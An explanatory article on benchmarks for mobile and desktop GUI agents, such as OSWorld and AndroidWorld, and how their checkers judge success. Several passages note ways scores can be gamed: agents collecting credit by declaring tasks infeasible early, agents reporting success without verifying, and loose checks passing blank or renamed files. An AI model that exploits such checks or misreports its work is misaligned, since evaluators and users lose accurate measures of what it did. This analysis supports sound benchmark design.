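# Benchmarks for Mobile and Desktop GUI Agents and How They Judge Task Success

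## What a GUI agent benchmark consists of

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out instructions by operating a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus of a computer or phone. It usually works from screenshots, and it acts by clicking, tapping, swiping and typing. A user might ask one to delete an expense from a budgeting app, tidy a spreadsheet or turn off Bluetooth. The agent is normally built around a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Software around the model, called the harness, supplies the prompt and screenshots, keeps a history of earlier steps and carries out the actions the model chooses.

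A benchmark for GUI agents consists of a set of tasks, software that prepares a machine for each one, and a procedure for deciding whether the agent completed it. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a desktop computer running Ubuntu Linux, in programs such as the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail client and the LibreOffice suite. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 phone tasks across 20 Android apps. Papers from late 2026 still report scores on both.

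### The parts of a task

Every task starts with an instruction in ordinary language and an initial state, which consists of the files, settings, open windows and app entries on the machine when the agent takes over. A badly chosen initial state can make a task meaningless. For example, an instruction to delete an expense is trivial if the expense does not exist, and nearly so if it is the only one on the list. AndroidWorld therefore adds the target expense along with others the agent should leave alone.

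OSWorld and AndroidWorld run agents on simulated hardware because each attempt changes the machine, and the next attempt has to start from the same state. OSWorld uses a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, and AndroidWorld uses an emulator, which simulates a phone. To set up a task, OSWorld restores a snapshot, a saved copy of the virtual machine's whole state, which undoes every change made since the copy was saved. It then copies in the task's files and opens the right windows. Xie and colleagues preferred this to saving a separate snapshot for each task, because each one would have taken up gigabytes. AndroidWorld always uses the same phone (a Pixel 6 running Android 13) and the same version of every app. It also sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 before each task, so that "tomorrow" always means the same day.

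At each step the agent receives an observation, usually a screenshot. Both benchmarks can also supply an accessibility tree, the kind of structured text list of on-screen elements that screen readers use. The screenshot and the tree both represent the screen state, which is what the device displays at a given moment. The broader machine state includes the files, databases and settings on the device, whether or not they are visible. For example, it includes a text message from yesterday even while the phone is showing the weather. The agent mostly has to work from the screen state, while the benchmark's own software can inspect both.

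The agent responds with an action. In OSWorld, it writes short Python commands, such as `click(300, 540)` to click at that point on the screen. AndroidWorld offers taps, long presses, swipes, typing, the home and back buttons, and a command for opening an app. An agent can also wait for a page to load, or stop and declare the task finished or impossible. OSWorld calls these two stopping signals DONE and FAIL. Some OSWorld tasks have no solution, and FAIL is the correct response to them.

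If an agent doesn't stop on its own, the attempt ends at the step limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their original experiments, while *PACT* (2026), a paper on training GUI agents, allowed 100 on the same tasks. AndroidWorld sets a separate limit for each task, at roughly twice the number of steps a human annotator needed. The limit is 10 steps for turning off Wi-Fi and 120 for saving a route in a map app. The trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw and did during an attempt.

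Then comes the verdict. In OSWorld and AndroidWorld a state checker delivers it, a program specific to the task that inspects the machine or screen state and returns a score. The success rate is the share of tasks judged complete. For OSWorld, *PACT* gives the formula as

SR = (1/369) × Σ 1[score of task j = 1.0]

where the sum runs over all 369 tasks and the bracketed term equals 1 if the task earned full marks and 0 otherwise. The paper's own agent completed 163 tasks, a success rate of 44.17%. Its phone counterpart completed 80 of AndroidWorld's 116, or 68.97%.

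### One text message, from reset to verdict

In one of AndroidWorld's shorter tasks, the agent must send a given message to a given number with the Simple SMS Messenger app. Before the attempt, the software picks a phone number and a message at random and writes them into the instruction. It then empties the SMS database, the file in which Android stores texts. Otherwise, a matching message left over from an earlier attempt would let the next agent pass without sending anything.

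The agent now has 12 steps. It might open the app, start a new conversation, enter the number, type the message, tap send and report the task complete. The report ends the attempt, but it is not evidence of success. The checker searches the SMS database for a message with the right number and text. The score is 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't, for example because the agent typed everything correctly but never pressed send. The software then empties the database again.

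### The formal definition

Xie and colleagues describe a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions taken in sequence. It has five components, written (S, O, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states the machine could be in. In the text-message task, a state includes the contents of the SMS database along with everything else on the phone.
- O is the set of possible observations: screenshots, accessibility trees and the instruction itself.
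- A is the set of actions open to the agent, including the signals for stopping.
- T : S × A → S is the transition function. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state, as when a tap on "send" leads to a state with a new row in the database.
- R : S × A → [0, 1] is the reward function, which turns the final state and the final action into a score between 0 and 1.

At step t, the machine is in state s_t. The agent sees the observation o_t and chooses the action a_t, and the machine then moves to s_(t+1) and displays o_(t+1). This repeats until the agent stops or reaches the limit. "Partially observable" means that the observation, such as a screenshot, shows only part of the machine's state. "Markov" means that s_(t+1) depends only on s_t and a_t.

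The agent receives a reward only at the end of the task. The reward is 1 if the objective is met, may be a fraction if it is partly met, and is 0 otherwise, except that the agent also earns credit for correctly declaring a task infeasible. R therefore needs the action as well as the state. If an agent changes nothing on an infeasible task, the final state is the same whether it ended with FAIL or DONE, but only FAIL should earn credit.

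R, as written, does not account for the path an agent takes, so two agents that leave the machine in the same state with the same final action get the same score, even if one took five steps and the other fourteen. The definition also simplifies how computers behave. T assigns exactly one next state to each action, but real machines load slowly, show pop-ups and fetch web pages that change. AndroidWorld's interface has an option to wait for the screen to settle before capturing it.

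### Scoring against a recorded demonstration

When AndroidWorld appeared, most evaluations instead compared each action an agent proposed with the action a person had taken in a recorded demonstration. Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) released 715,142 such recordings in *Android in the Wild*, covering some 30,000 distinct instructions on emulated phones. AndroidControl, which Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, has fewer demonstrations (15,283), but it spans 833 apps and adds a written instruction for every step, such as "set the hours to 6".

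This kind of test, called offline evaluation, uses recordings instead of a running phone. At each step, a program shows the agent the goal and the recorded screenshot, then compares the agent's proposed action with the recorded one. It then moves on to the next recorded screenshot, even if the two actions differ. In Android in the Wild, two taps match if they lie within 14% of the screen from each other, or if both land on the same element after the program has enlarged its outline to 240%. Two scrolls match if both are vertical or both are horizontal. The partial score is the number of matching actions divided by the length of the recording, while the complete score requires every action to match. AndroidControl measures step accuracy, the share of individual steps the agent gets right.

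Step accuracy can be much higher than the task completion rate, because one wrong step can make the whole task fail. Li and colleagues calculate the effect for five-step tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p⁵, so completing 95% of tasks requires 99% step accuracy. By the same arithmetic, their best model's 71.5% step accuracy on whole-task instructions would mean completing about 19% of five-step tasks. They note that the calculation assumes agents don't recover from mistakes. A recording can't be used to test that assumption, and scoring against one can also mark correct alternative actions as wrong.

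One instruction in Android in the Wild is to show next week's schedule in Google Calendar. Suppose the demonstrator opens the app, switches to week view and moves forward one week, while an agent opens the app, taps a date in next week and then switches to week view. On a real phone, both routes end on the same screen. Against the recording, the agent's second action is wrong because the demonstrator tapped the view menu at that point. The program then presents the third recorded screenshot, which shows the current week in week view, a screen the agent's tap would not have produced. If the agent sensibly moves forward a week from there, it has matched two actions out of three and fails the task under the complete score. Rawles and colleagues report a smaller case of the same fault, in which pressing the phone's back button counts as an error if the demonstrator used the app's own back arrow.

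If the agent mistakenly opens the settings menu at the second step on a live phone, it would see the settings, go back and carry on, and a check of the final screen would pass it. The recording doesn't include the settings menu. The program marks the tap wrong and skips to the screen that follows the correct tap, so the agent never sees the result of its error and has nothing to undo. According to *UItron* (2025), a failed step offline always means a failed task, while a live environment leaves room to explore and recover. The recordings probably contain few examples of recovery either, since both teams told their annotators to avoid unnecessary actions.

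Detours are common even in successful runs. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, tested eleven models on 169 tasks in live Android apps, using maps of each app that include alternative valid routes. Of 1,294 successful runs, 663 (51%) contained either a departure from those routes or a loop of repeated, useless actions. AI evaluators labelled the steps and human experts checked a one-in-ten sample, so the percentage may not be exact. A benchmark that required runs to match one clean recording perfectly would have failed roughly half of these successful runs.

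*GUI-Libra* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms of probabilities. Several actions may be valid on a given screen, so an agent's chance of picking a valid one is its chance of picking the demonstrated action plus its chance of picking some other valid action. A recording can measure only the first. Two agents with equal step accuracy may therefore differ considerably in how many of their "errors" were valid actions. Success on a live device also depends on the screens that an agent's earlier choices lead to, and the recording may not include those screens.

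The demonstrations can also be wrong. Rawles and colleagues treat the complete score as a lower bound on true success because human checkers generally passed more attempts than the matching program did. But that lower bound depends on the recording reaching its goal. In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) had annotators review 20,000 recordings from Android in the Wild, and only 84% reached their goal.

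Sun and colleagues also tested how well step accuracy ranks agents by comparing it with the verdicts of people who watched each attempt on a phone. Step accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human verdicts, where 1 means identical order, while the language model GPT-4o, judging whole attempts, reached 0.94. A small agent of their own matched 67.6% of the demonstrated actions and Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, matched 49.2%, but the small agent completed fewer of the goals (35.0% against 39.2%). The small agent had trained on demonstrations collected by the same procedure, so it had probably learned the annotators' habits as well as their skills.

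### What recordings are still good for

Rawles and colleagues knew the drawbacks of offline scoring when they chose it in 2023. Phones do not generally report whether a task has succeeded, and a person watching an agent in real time must concentrate constantly and still makes mistakes. Comparing actions takes little effort and is repeatable. It also works for apps that are hard to reset to a known state, which is one reason AndroidControl can cover 833 apps and AndroidWorld only 20.

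That breadth is useful for studying training. Using AndroidControl, Li and colleagues found that step accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. They extrapolated that an agent would need two million demonstrations to complete 95% of five-step tasks of familiar kinds, and 150 million for unfamiliar kinds. These figures are rough, but the gap between them is informative, and finding it required running the same test on many versions of one model. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) also describes single-step scoring as well suited to agents that learn from fixed datasets.

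Developers still use it for quick comparisons. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) reports step matching on AndroidControl alongside live tests. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, built a toolkit that runs more than 30 models on five collections of recordings. As a partial fix, they also propose adding the agent's own action and reasoning to the history it sees at later steps whenever its action matches the recording. Across six models, the resulting step scores tracked success on AndroidWorld more closely than ordinary offline scores did. The agent still never leaves the recorded path, and Qu and colleagues present the method as an approximation to live testing rather than a substitute for it.

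### Three questions behind a score

A live test does not require the agent to follow one person's route, but its success rate still combines three questions. The first is whether the agent did what the user asked, which in the text-message task depends only on whether the phone sent the right text to the right number. The second is whether the checker judged the attempt correctly. It may reject an attempt that completed the task (a false failure) or accept one that did not (a false success). The third is what a pass shows about the agent's ability. Even a correct verdict on a single message does not establish whether the agent could manage a longer text, a cluttered inbox or a second attempt at the same task.

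## Reading success from the state of a desktop computer

People usually ask a desktop agent to make a lasting change to the computer, such as editing a file, updating a setting or deleting a record. OSWorld's checkers mostly inspect the files and settings directly for that change, and read the screen only for certain tasks. Xie and colleagues released OSWorld in April 2024, and the later Windows and macOS benchmarks reused much of its design.

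Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu for the main set because its open-source programs give a checker easier access to their data, and because Windows and macOS raise copyright problems. Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve a single program or the operating system itself. The other 101 need several programs, such as copying a table from an invoice in Google Drive into a spreadsheet. Most instructions come from sources people use for computer help, including Reddit, YouTube, WikiHow and official manuals. These sources seldom describe work across several programs, so the team wrote many of those tasks itself. It also took 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks.

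### A task as a configuration file

A configuration file defines each task. In one example, the user wants a bookkeeping spreadsheet brought up to date from a folder of receipts. The file has three main parts:

- `instruction` holds the request, which is the only part the agent receives.
- `config` prepares the machine. It downloads the spreadsheet and the receipt images, then opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc.
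- `evaluator` lists what the software should do once the agent has stopped, including which files to fetch and which function to run on them.

The agent therefore starts with the spreadsheet already open. Xie and colleagues reasoned that people often want help in the middle of a job, not just after switching the computer on. Other configuration files turn a presentation to its fifth slide or resize a window. If a program has no command for reaching the right state, the set-up script reaches it by clicking and typing. The benchmark has 302 distinct initial states, and each task's set-up took about an hour to write.

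The exact arrangement of windows on the screen affects how well an agent does. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent built on GPT-4V did relatively well, completing about half. Before the agent began, they moved the windows, shrank them or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Its success rate fell by more than 60%, although the requests were the same. Leaving window positions to chance would therefore add a good deal of noise to a benchmark's scores.

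A configuration file can't always set up the eight OSWorld tasks that depend on Google Drive, because a change of network address can make the set-up fail. Xie and colleagues let testers configure these tasks by hand or leave them out, so some published OSWorld scores cover 361 tasks.

### From the final state to a score

When the agent stops work on the bookkeeping task, its latest changes may exist only in the open LibreOffice window. The checker reads the file on disk, so the software first runs post-processing, which can include saving files or reopening programs. For this task, it brings the spreadsheet's window to the front so that a save command will reach it. If post-processing saves the file, an agent that made the right edits but did not save them is not penalized.

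Functions called getters then collect the evidence. One getter copies the finished spreadsheet out of the virtual machine. Another downloads a reference spreadsheet from cloud storage. A person filled in this reference correctly beforehand.

The evaluation function for this task, `compare_table`, compares the two using a rule that lists the sheets and cell ranges to check, beginning with A1 to A8. The rule type is "fuzzy", which allows an inexact match. Cells outside the listed ranges do not affect the result.

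The function returns the task's score. Many checks can only pass or fail, but some measure how closely the result resembles the goal and can return a fraction. *PACT*'s success-rate formula counts a fraction as a failure.

OSWorld has 134 evaluation functions for its 369 tasks, because one function can serve many tasks with different rules. One of them, `compare_table`, checks a task in which the user wants a sheet renamed "LARS Resources", then copied, with the copy placed before "Sheet 2" and marked "(Backup)". For this task, OSWorld gives the function one rule for the sheets' names and others for their contents. A final screenshot would probably show the sheet names in the right order along the bottom of the window, but the contents of only one sheet, so an empty sheet with the right name could pass for a backup.

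A screenshot would be even less useful for judging success in the Amazon task, where the user wants to remove all the cookies (small records that websites store in the browser) that Amazon may have saved. If the agent closed the settings page after finishing, the last screenshot might show an ordinary web page, as it would if the agent had done nothing. The getter retrieves Chrome's cookie data from the virtual machine, and a function checks whether any cookies from `.amazon.com` remain. Going by the simplified code in the paper, the function checks only for Amazon's cookies, so an agent that deleted every site's cookies would also pass.

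Sometimes the screen is the best evidence of success. In another task, the user has drafted a reminder to people who haven't paid their tuition fees and wants the agent to add their addresses from a payment record. Because the message is still a draft, the checker reads the open window's accessibility tree and looks for each address in the "To" field. Although it checks the screen state, it is still a fixed program looking for exact text. A screenshot would contain much the same information if all the addresses fit on the screen.

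Each program keeps its data in its own way, so the team had to find a source of evidence for each:

| Program | Single-program tasks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc, Impress and Writer | 117 | The finished file, compared with a reference or inspected for one property, such as page style |
| Chrome | 46 | The running browser, read through an automation library; the source code of web pages |
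| GIMP, an image editor | 26 | The finished image; configuration files |
| VS Code, a code editor | 23 | The edited file; the settings file; reports from an extension that the team wrote |
| VLC, a media player | 17 | The player's web interface; its configuration file; finished media files; the accessibility tree |
| Thunderbird, a mail client | 15 | Files in the user's profile folder; the accessibility tree for unsent messages |

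The remaining 24 single-program tasks concern the operating system. Some evidence of success can be read only with extra preparation. For example, OSWorld opens a debugging port in Chrome so that a program outside the virtual machine can inspect the browser. The team also used a reverse-engineering tool to read the account details that Thunderbird encrypts.

### Answers that change from day to day

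A stored reference works only if the correct answer stays the same. Some OSWorld tasks ask for a figure that changes, such as a paper's citation count. For these tasks, the getter looks up the current value on the web at scoring time, and the evaluation function compares the agent's answer with it.

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu et al., 2026), a benchmark for macOS, includes the code of a similar check for a weather task. The agent saves the current conditions to a file, and the checker then fetches the weather again and compares the two readings. It accepts differences of up to 2 °C in temperature, 5 km/h in wind speed, 10 percentage points in humidity and 0.5 mm in precipitation. These margins are a compromise between allowing for changes in the weather and rejecting lucky guesses.

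Fu and colleagues describe all their checkers as deterministic, meaning the same machine state always produces the same result. The weather check meets that definition only if the weather counts as part of the machine's state, because the same file could pass today and fail tomorrow.

Another of their published checks has a similar problem with dates. It decides whether a reminder is due next week by adding one to the current week number. In the last week of a year, this gives a week that does not exist, so the code would reject a correct reminder for the first week of January.

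### Tasks with no solution

Thirty of OSWorld's tasks (8.1%) are infeasible. Some ask for a feature that the program no longer has, and others ask for one that never existed, though a real user thought it did. Ten of the thirty are GIMP tasks. An agent gets credit on an infeasible task only if it signals FAIL, and it scores 0 if it signals FAIL on a task that has a solution.

These tasks are useful because an assistant that claims to have changed a non-existent setting could mislead its user. But the signal doesn't show whether the agent gave up because it searched the menus and correctly concluded that the feature was missing, or because it got stuck.

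An agent that answered every task with FAIL at the first step would complete 30 of 369 tasks, or 8.13%. That would have beaten 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input in the original paper, where the best score was 12.24%. Xie and colleagues saw agents gain credit this way, and report that Gemini-Pro tended to give up easily when it had only screenshots. In that setting, its vision model completed 5.80% of all tasks but 16.33% of those in GIMP and VS Code, which together account for half of the infeasible tasks. Its tendency to give up probably explains part of the difference.

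Xie and colleagues instructed agents not to declare failure too readily. The distortion also matters less for stronger agents, because when they give up early they fail feasible tasks that they would otherwise have completed.

### Moving the checks to Windows

How much of a checker can be reused on another operating system depends on where its evidence comes from. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 of their tasks to Windows, replacing LibreOffice with Microsoft Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They could reuse the document checks because both suites can save the same file formats. For Thunderbird, they had to allow for a slightly different profile folder.

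They also ran a GPT-4V agent on both systems and found a correlation of 0.7 between its results, which they took as a sign that findings carry over reliably from one system to the other. The evidence is thin, because the agent completed only about two of the 43 tasks on Ubuntu (4.88%) and about one on Windows (2.55%).

Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a larger Windows benchmark, *Windows AgentArena*, with 154 tasks. They adapted about two thirds of these from OSWorld and wrote the rest for Windows programs such as File Explorer, Notepad, Paint and the Settings app. For the adapted tasks, they changed file paths and replaced Linux terminal commands with commands for PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. They also built a new connection to the browsers and corrected some instructions and checkers.

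Bonatti and colleagues kept the same scoring method and still gave credit for correctly declaring a task infeasible. For example, if the user wants double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, a program can compare the agent's document with a correct one. Because each task's score depends on only one machine, the tasks can run in parallel on many cloud virtual machines, which cuts a full evaluation to as little as 20 minutes.

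A newer Windows benchmark, *WindowsWorld* (2026), also checks intermediate steps, and 78% of its tasks involve several applications.

### The macOS benchmarks

Xie and colleagues left macOS out of OSWorld because they understood that installing it on other companies' hardware was illegal under Apple's licence. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) avoided the problem by using real Mac minis rented from Amazon's cloud service. Its 202 tasks cover 30 applications, 28 of which exist only on macOS. After each attempt, the software connects to the Mac and runs a checking script in the background. The scripts use the system's command line, JavaScript or AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling applications.

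The Mac tasks come in up to five languages, with both the instruction and the system's menus translated. Yang and colleagues kept file names and proper nouns unchanged in the instructions, so a check for a particular file can stay the same even when the agent works through Arabic menus.

Their scoring is simpler than OSWorld's. The reward function takes only the final state as input and returns success or failure, so it cannot reward an agent for correctly declaring a task infeasible. In a separate set of 29 tasks, a deceptive pop-up appears while the agent is working. The final state might not show which button the agent clicked, so another program runs alongside the agent and records the click.

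MacAgentBench is larger, with 676 tasks in 25 applications. Fu and colleagues began with 169 tasks and made four versions of each, changing the names, dates and wording and updating the checkers to match. The checkers use 156 getters, of which 88 run ordinary system commands, 48 use AppleScript and 20 are longer Python programs. AppleScript lets a checker get a reminder's due date from the Reminders app instead of decoding the app's files. The checkers also award partial credit on the 140 tasks that span several applications.

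The two teams also reset their machines differently. According to Fu and colleagues, restoring a Mac in macOSWorld takes about 15 minutes. Their own virtual machines read from one shared disk image, and each stores only the changes made during its task. Deleting those changes restores the original state, and a new machine is ready in about 30 seconds.

*MacArena* has 421 tasks in 50 applications. It adapts tasks from OSWorld, draws on material from macOSWorld, and adds 49 new tasks. It runs on Apple's current processors, which its makers say macOSWorld's virtual machines do not support.

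### Any route to the goal, and one checker per task

The main argument for checking the final state is that any route to the goal counts. In one OSWorld task, the user wants the subtitles removed from a video and saved as a separate file. A GPT-4V agent opened a terminal and did both with `ffmpeg`, a command-line program, producing the files the user had asked for.

Judging success from the computer's state also lets a benchmark compare agents with very different tools. Fu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same Mac tasks with two sets of tools. It completed 39.2% of the tasks with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and 73.7% with OpenClaw, a harness that adds a command line, AppleScript and ready-made instructions for common jobs.

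That freedom is a drawback for anyone measuring skill with the graphical interface. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) compares two ways of connecting a model to a Mac's interface. An agent with a command line can bypass the interface on many MacAgentBench tasks, so those tasks would not provide a useful comparison. The researchers therefore selected 28 tasks in Clock, Safari, System Settings and Contacts that cannot be completed without the interface. Even on those tasks, 28.6% of their own system's 998 tool calls were shell commands.

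An instruction may also specify how to do the task. Xie and colleagues describe an agent that trimmed a video with `ffmpeg` although the user had told it to use GIMP. A checker that inspects only the finished video cannot detect that the agent used the wrong tool.

The other advantage is repeatability. A fixed program returns the same result for the same evidence, so two laboratories that produce identical spreadsheets will get the same score when the program compares them with a stored reference file. Anyone can also read the program's code to see what it requires.

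This method takes a great deal of manual work. Writing and testing the checker for one OSWorld task took about two hours on average. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the benchmark over more than three months, including 400 hours of double-checking. Two people who had not worked on a task then attempted it, looking for unclear instructions and wrong verdicts. Fu and colleagues also ran one strong agent on every task and read its logs. They found no wrong verdicts, but this test covers only the routes the agent took.

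Checkers also need maintenance. Fu and colleagues took 63 tasks from an earlier benchmark, macOSArena, and found that its checking scripts no longer worked because a new version of macOS had changed the applications' menus and AppleScript commands. They rewrote the scripts and dropped four tasks from their collection because bugs in macOS made the checks unreliable. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how OSWorld's makers corrected tasks that users had reported as faulty and released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

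The need for a checker also affects which tasks a benchmark includes. Xie and colleagues favoured programs whose data they could read, and a task whose result leaves no readable trace is hard to include. Longer tasks require the checker to test more conditions. OSWorld 2.0, the successor from June 2026, has only 108 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, each has many weighted checkpoints, and a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours to complete one.

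## Reading success from the state of an Android device

Rawles and colleagues released AndroidWorld in May 2024, a month after OSWorld. Its checkers also look mostly for lasting changes, such as a new calendar event or a deleted file. Android apps tend to store their data in the same few ways, so the same checking code can work for many apps. For example, tasks about file management, note-taking and media playback all use the same test for whether a file exists.

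Each of the 116 tasks is a template with its own code for setting up the starting data, checking the result and cleaning up. Because the emulated phone and its clock are fixed, differences between attempts should come from the task's data and the agent.

AndroidWorld uses unmodified apps. AndroidEnv, the earlier software library that connects AndroidWorld to the emulator, detects success from log messages that a developer has to add to each app's source code. Rawles and colleagues thought this suited games, where success is easy to define, but they wanted checks that would work on ordinary apps.

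### From the database to a verdict

The checker connects to the device through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a developer tool for sending commands to an Android device from a computer. Android normally prevents one app from reading another's private data, but on the emulator, adb gives AndroidWorld access to the system settings and the whole file system, including the apps' databases.

Many Android apps keep their data in SQLite databases, each stored in a single file. The tables have one row for each item, such as an expense or a calendar event. After the agent attempts a task, the checker reads the relevant rows and compares them with what the task requires.

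For the text-message task, the file is `mmssms.db`, which belongs to Android's telephone service, not to Simple SMS Messenger. A matching message sent from another app would probably pass too, even though the instruction names Simple SMS Messenger.

In one calendar task, the agent must create an event with a given date, hour, title, description and length. The check, `event_exists(event)`, searches Simple Calendar Pro's database for a row with those details. An agent that sets the wrong length fails because the row it creates doesn't match.

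For a deletion, the test is reversed. If the task is to clear a day's events, the initialisation code adds events on that day and decoys, which the paper calls "noise", on other days. The check is `!sql_rows_exist(expected_events)` ("!" means "not"). This shortened code tests only whether the target events are gone. To catch an agent that emptied the whole calendar, a checker must also confirm that the decoys are still there.

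A stricter kind of test compares complete lists. For a playlist in the VLC media player, the checker fetches the playlist's contents and passes the task only if they match the requested files in the requested order. This catches extra videos and videos in the wrong order, which a test that only checked that each file was present would miss.

Twenty-five of the 116 tasks are questions about data on the phone, such as how many runs the user went on this week. The checker compares the agent's reply with the expected answer. The instruction specifies a format, in this case a single integer, so an agent that replies "You went on three runs" fails even if the number is right.

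In the other 91 tasks, the agent has to do something on the phone. The paper's task list and sample code suggest this breakdown:

| Main evidence | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 43 | Adding a recipe |
| Files | 24 | Moving a note to another folder |
| System settings and services | 16 | Turning off Bluetooth |
| Elements on the final screen | 7 | Pausing the stopwatch |
| A file and a database | 1 | Writing a note and texting its contents |

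Changes in layout should affect checks of stored data less than checks of the screen. Rawles and colleagues also ran their agent on an emulated Pixel 5 with Android 12, where some screens look different. It scored 28.4%, close to its 30.6% on the standard phone. This suggests that both the agent and the checks still worked despite the differences, although the test covered only one alternative device.

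### Lasting and on-screen evidence

In one of the seven tasks that rely on the screen, the user wants a timer set to a given length but not started. The check, `timer_displays(time, ui_hierarchy)`, looks for the requested hours, minutes and seconds in the list of elements on the final screen.

The verdict therefore depends on which screen the agent stops on. If an agent correctly sets a timer for 1 hour and 5 minutes but returns to the home screen before reporting that it has finished, the checker would fail it, because the home screen doesn't display the timer. An agent that stayed on the timer screen would pass. A calendar task would pass in either case, because the event stays in the database.

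Rawles and colleagues read the screen only where they found inspecting the system's stored state impractical. Some tasks can be checked only from the screen. In one, the agent must enter a new contact's details without saving them, so the correct result exists only on the open form.

Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, make the distinction more precise. Their benchmark, AnyAppBench, appeared in September 2026 and tests whether agents can do the same task in different apps. It combines 100 task templates with 52 apps to make 520 pairs, each with its own checker. They classify the checkers by the evidence they use:

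- A durable-state checker reads data that persists on the phone, such as a database row, a file, a contact or a stored preference.
- A UI-state checker reads what the app is displaying or doing at the end of the attempt, because the app does not expose the result in lasting storage.
- A hybrid checker uses both kinds of evidence, or uses a different kind depending on the app.

AnyAppBench's timer task has a hybrid checker. Two of its clock apps save alarms and timers to lasting storage, while the others only show them on the screen. Whether the result persists therefore depends on the app as well as the task. An agent that returns to the home screen after setting a timer could pass in one clock app and fail in another, unless the checker reopens the app before reading its screen.

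Of the 100 templates, 56 have durable-state checkers, 28 have UI-state checkers and 16 have hybrid ones. The durable group includes all ten text-message templates and none of the ten clock templates. Benchmarks can also use different evidence for the same kind of task. AndroidWorld reads Retro Music's song queue from a database, but AnyAppBench's default evidence for a music queue is the screen.

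### Parameterised tasks

Most AndroidWorld templates have blanks for details such as names, dates and amounts. A random seed, a number that fixes all the software's random choices, determines what fills them. Two laboratories can test their agents on identical tasks by using the same seed, and a new seed produces a new version of each task.

The details affect the starting data and the success condition as well as the instruction. Suppose the task is to delete all the events "this {day_of_week}" and the seed gives Thursday, which is 19 October by the phone's fixed clock. The initialisation code has to put the target events on that date and the decoys on other dates, and the checker has to check whether the events on that date are gone.

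Sometimes the seed changes the task itself. In one note-editing task, the agent may have to add text at the top of a note, add it at the bottom or replace the contents. The checker determines what the finished file should contain in each case and compares the actual file with it. Some of these versions are harder than others, so an agent's score can vary with the seed.

For the questions, AndroidWorld calculates the expected answer from the starting data. It can count matching items, add up their values or return a detail unchanged, such as a title. Random decoys could change the answer. If the question is which events the user has on 15 October, a decoy on that date would add a second correct title, and the checker would reject an answer that listed both. The task definition therefore includes an exclusion condition that prevents the software from creating decoys on that date.

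Rawles and colleagues also used a language model to draft definitions for these questions. The drafts had missing or invented fields and vague instructions, so a person had to review them. Still, the team found that correcting a draft could be faster than writing a definition from scratch. Six volunteers who tried the full set of tasks found more than 30 bugs, which the team fixed.

Some problems remained, and Midscene's developers changed several checks before testing their GUI agent, as their *AndroidWorld Benchmark Report* explains. In one task, the user asks for the first event after a given time. The correct event could start at exactly that time, which "after" may not include, so the developers moved the event one minute later. They also began accepting recipe quantities without units if the amount was right. The check for minimum brightness always expected a setting of 1, but Android's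 actual minimum is 0. Midscene's score of 93.1% is therefore for a slightly modified version of the benchmark.

Task initialisation can also fail. AndroidWorld writes the starting expenses directly into the Pro Expense app's database, which fails if the app hasn't yet created its tables. Midscene added a wait to prevent this. It also added a check that the messages needed for two text-message tasks were visible before the agent began.

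In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) propose that every generated version of a task should be feasible, have data consistent with everything else on the device, and not already be complete when the agent starts. They argue that software should test every version for these conditions, because a benchmark with millions of versions could contain many broken ones that nobody has seen. Of the eleven benchmarks they compare, only their own fully meets this standard, though they credit AndroidWorld with partial safeguards.

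AndroidWorld deliberately breaks the third condition in a few tasks. For example, the ordinary Wi-Fi task has a "verify" version with the same instruction, but the setting is already right and the agent only has to confirm it. An agent that reports success without checking leaves the phone in the same state as one that checks, so a test of the final setting passes both.

Templates without blanks produce the same task every time. One always requires a saved map route that includes the same two places in Liechtenstein, and another is always "Take one photo".

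### Half credit for combined tasks

Because each task has its own initialisation and check, Rawles and colleagues could join two tasks together. In one combined task, the user wants a note written in the Markor app and its contents sent as a text message. The score is

(note exists with the right text + message exists with the right number and text) / 2

where each part equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that writes the note but never sends it scores 0.5. Another task awards half credit for turning on Wi-Fi and half for opening a given app. The team saw these partial scores as a way to help agents improve, since an agent that learns by trial and error gets some signal before it can do the whole task.

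The published results show that AndroidWorld's success rate includes half credit, so it is an average score and not strictly the share of tasks completed. Rawles and colleagues report 30.6% for their best agent, which matches a total score of 35.5 out of 116. Completing 35 tasks would give 30.2%, and completing 36 would give 31.0%.

Each half point adds only 0.43 percentage points to the score. *PACT*'s formula for OSWorld ignores partial scores, so under that formula an agent with 35 complete tasks and one half-complete task would score 30.2%.

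### A drawing task that checks only the file name

State checks are less informative when the user cares about a file's contents but the check covers only its name. In one task, the user wants a new drawing in Simple Draw Pro, saved under a given name in the Pictures folder. The check, `file_exists(file_path)`, tests only whether a file with that name exists in that folder.

A blank canvas would pass this check, and so would an old picture that the agent renamed and moved there with the file manager, without opening the drawing app. The instruction doesn't specify a subject, so a blank canvas arguably satisfies it, though few users would want one. If the user had asked for a red house, the same check would still detect an agent that forgot to save or chose the wrong folder, but it wouldn't show whether the picture contained a red house.

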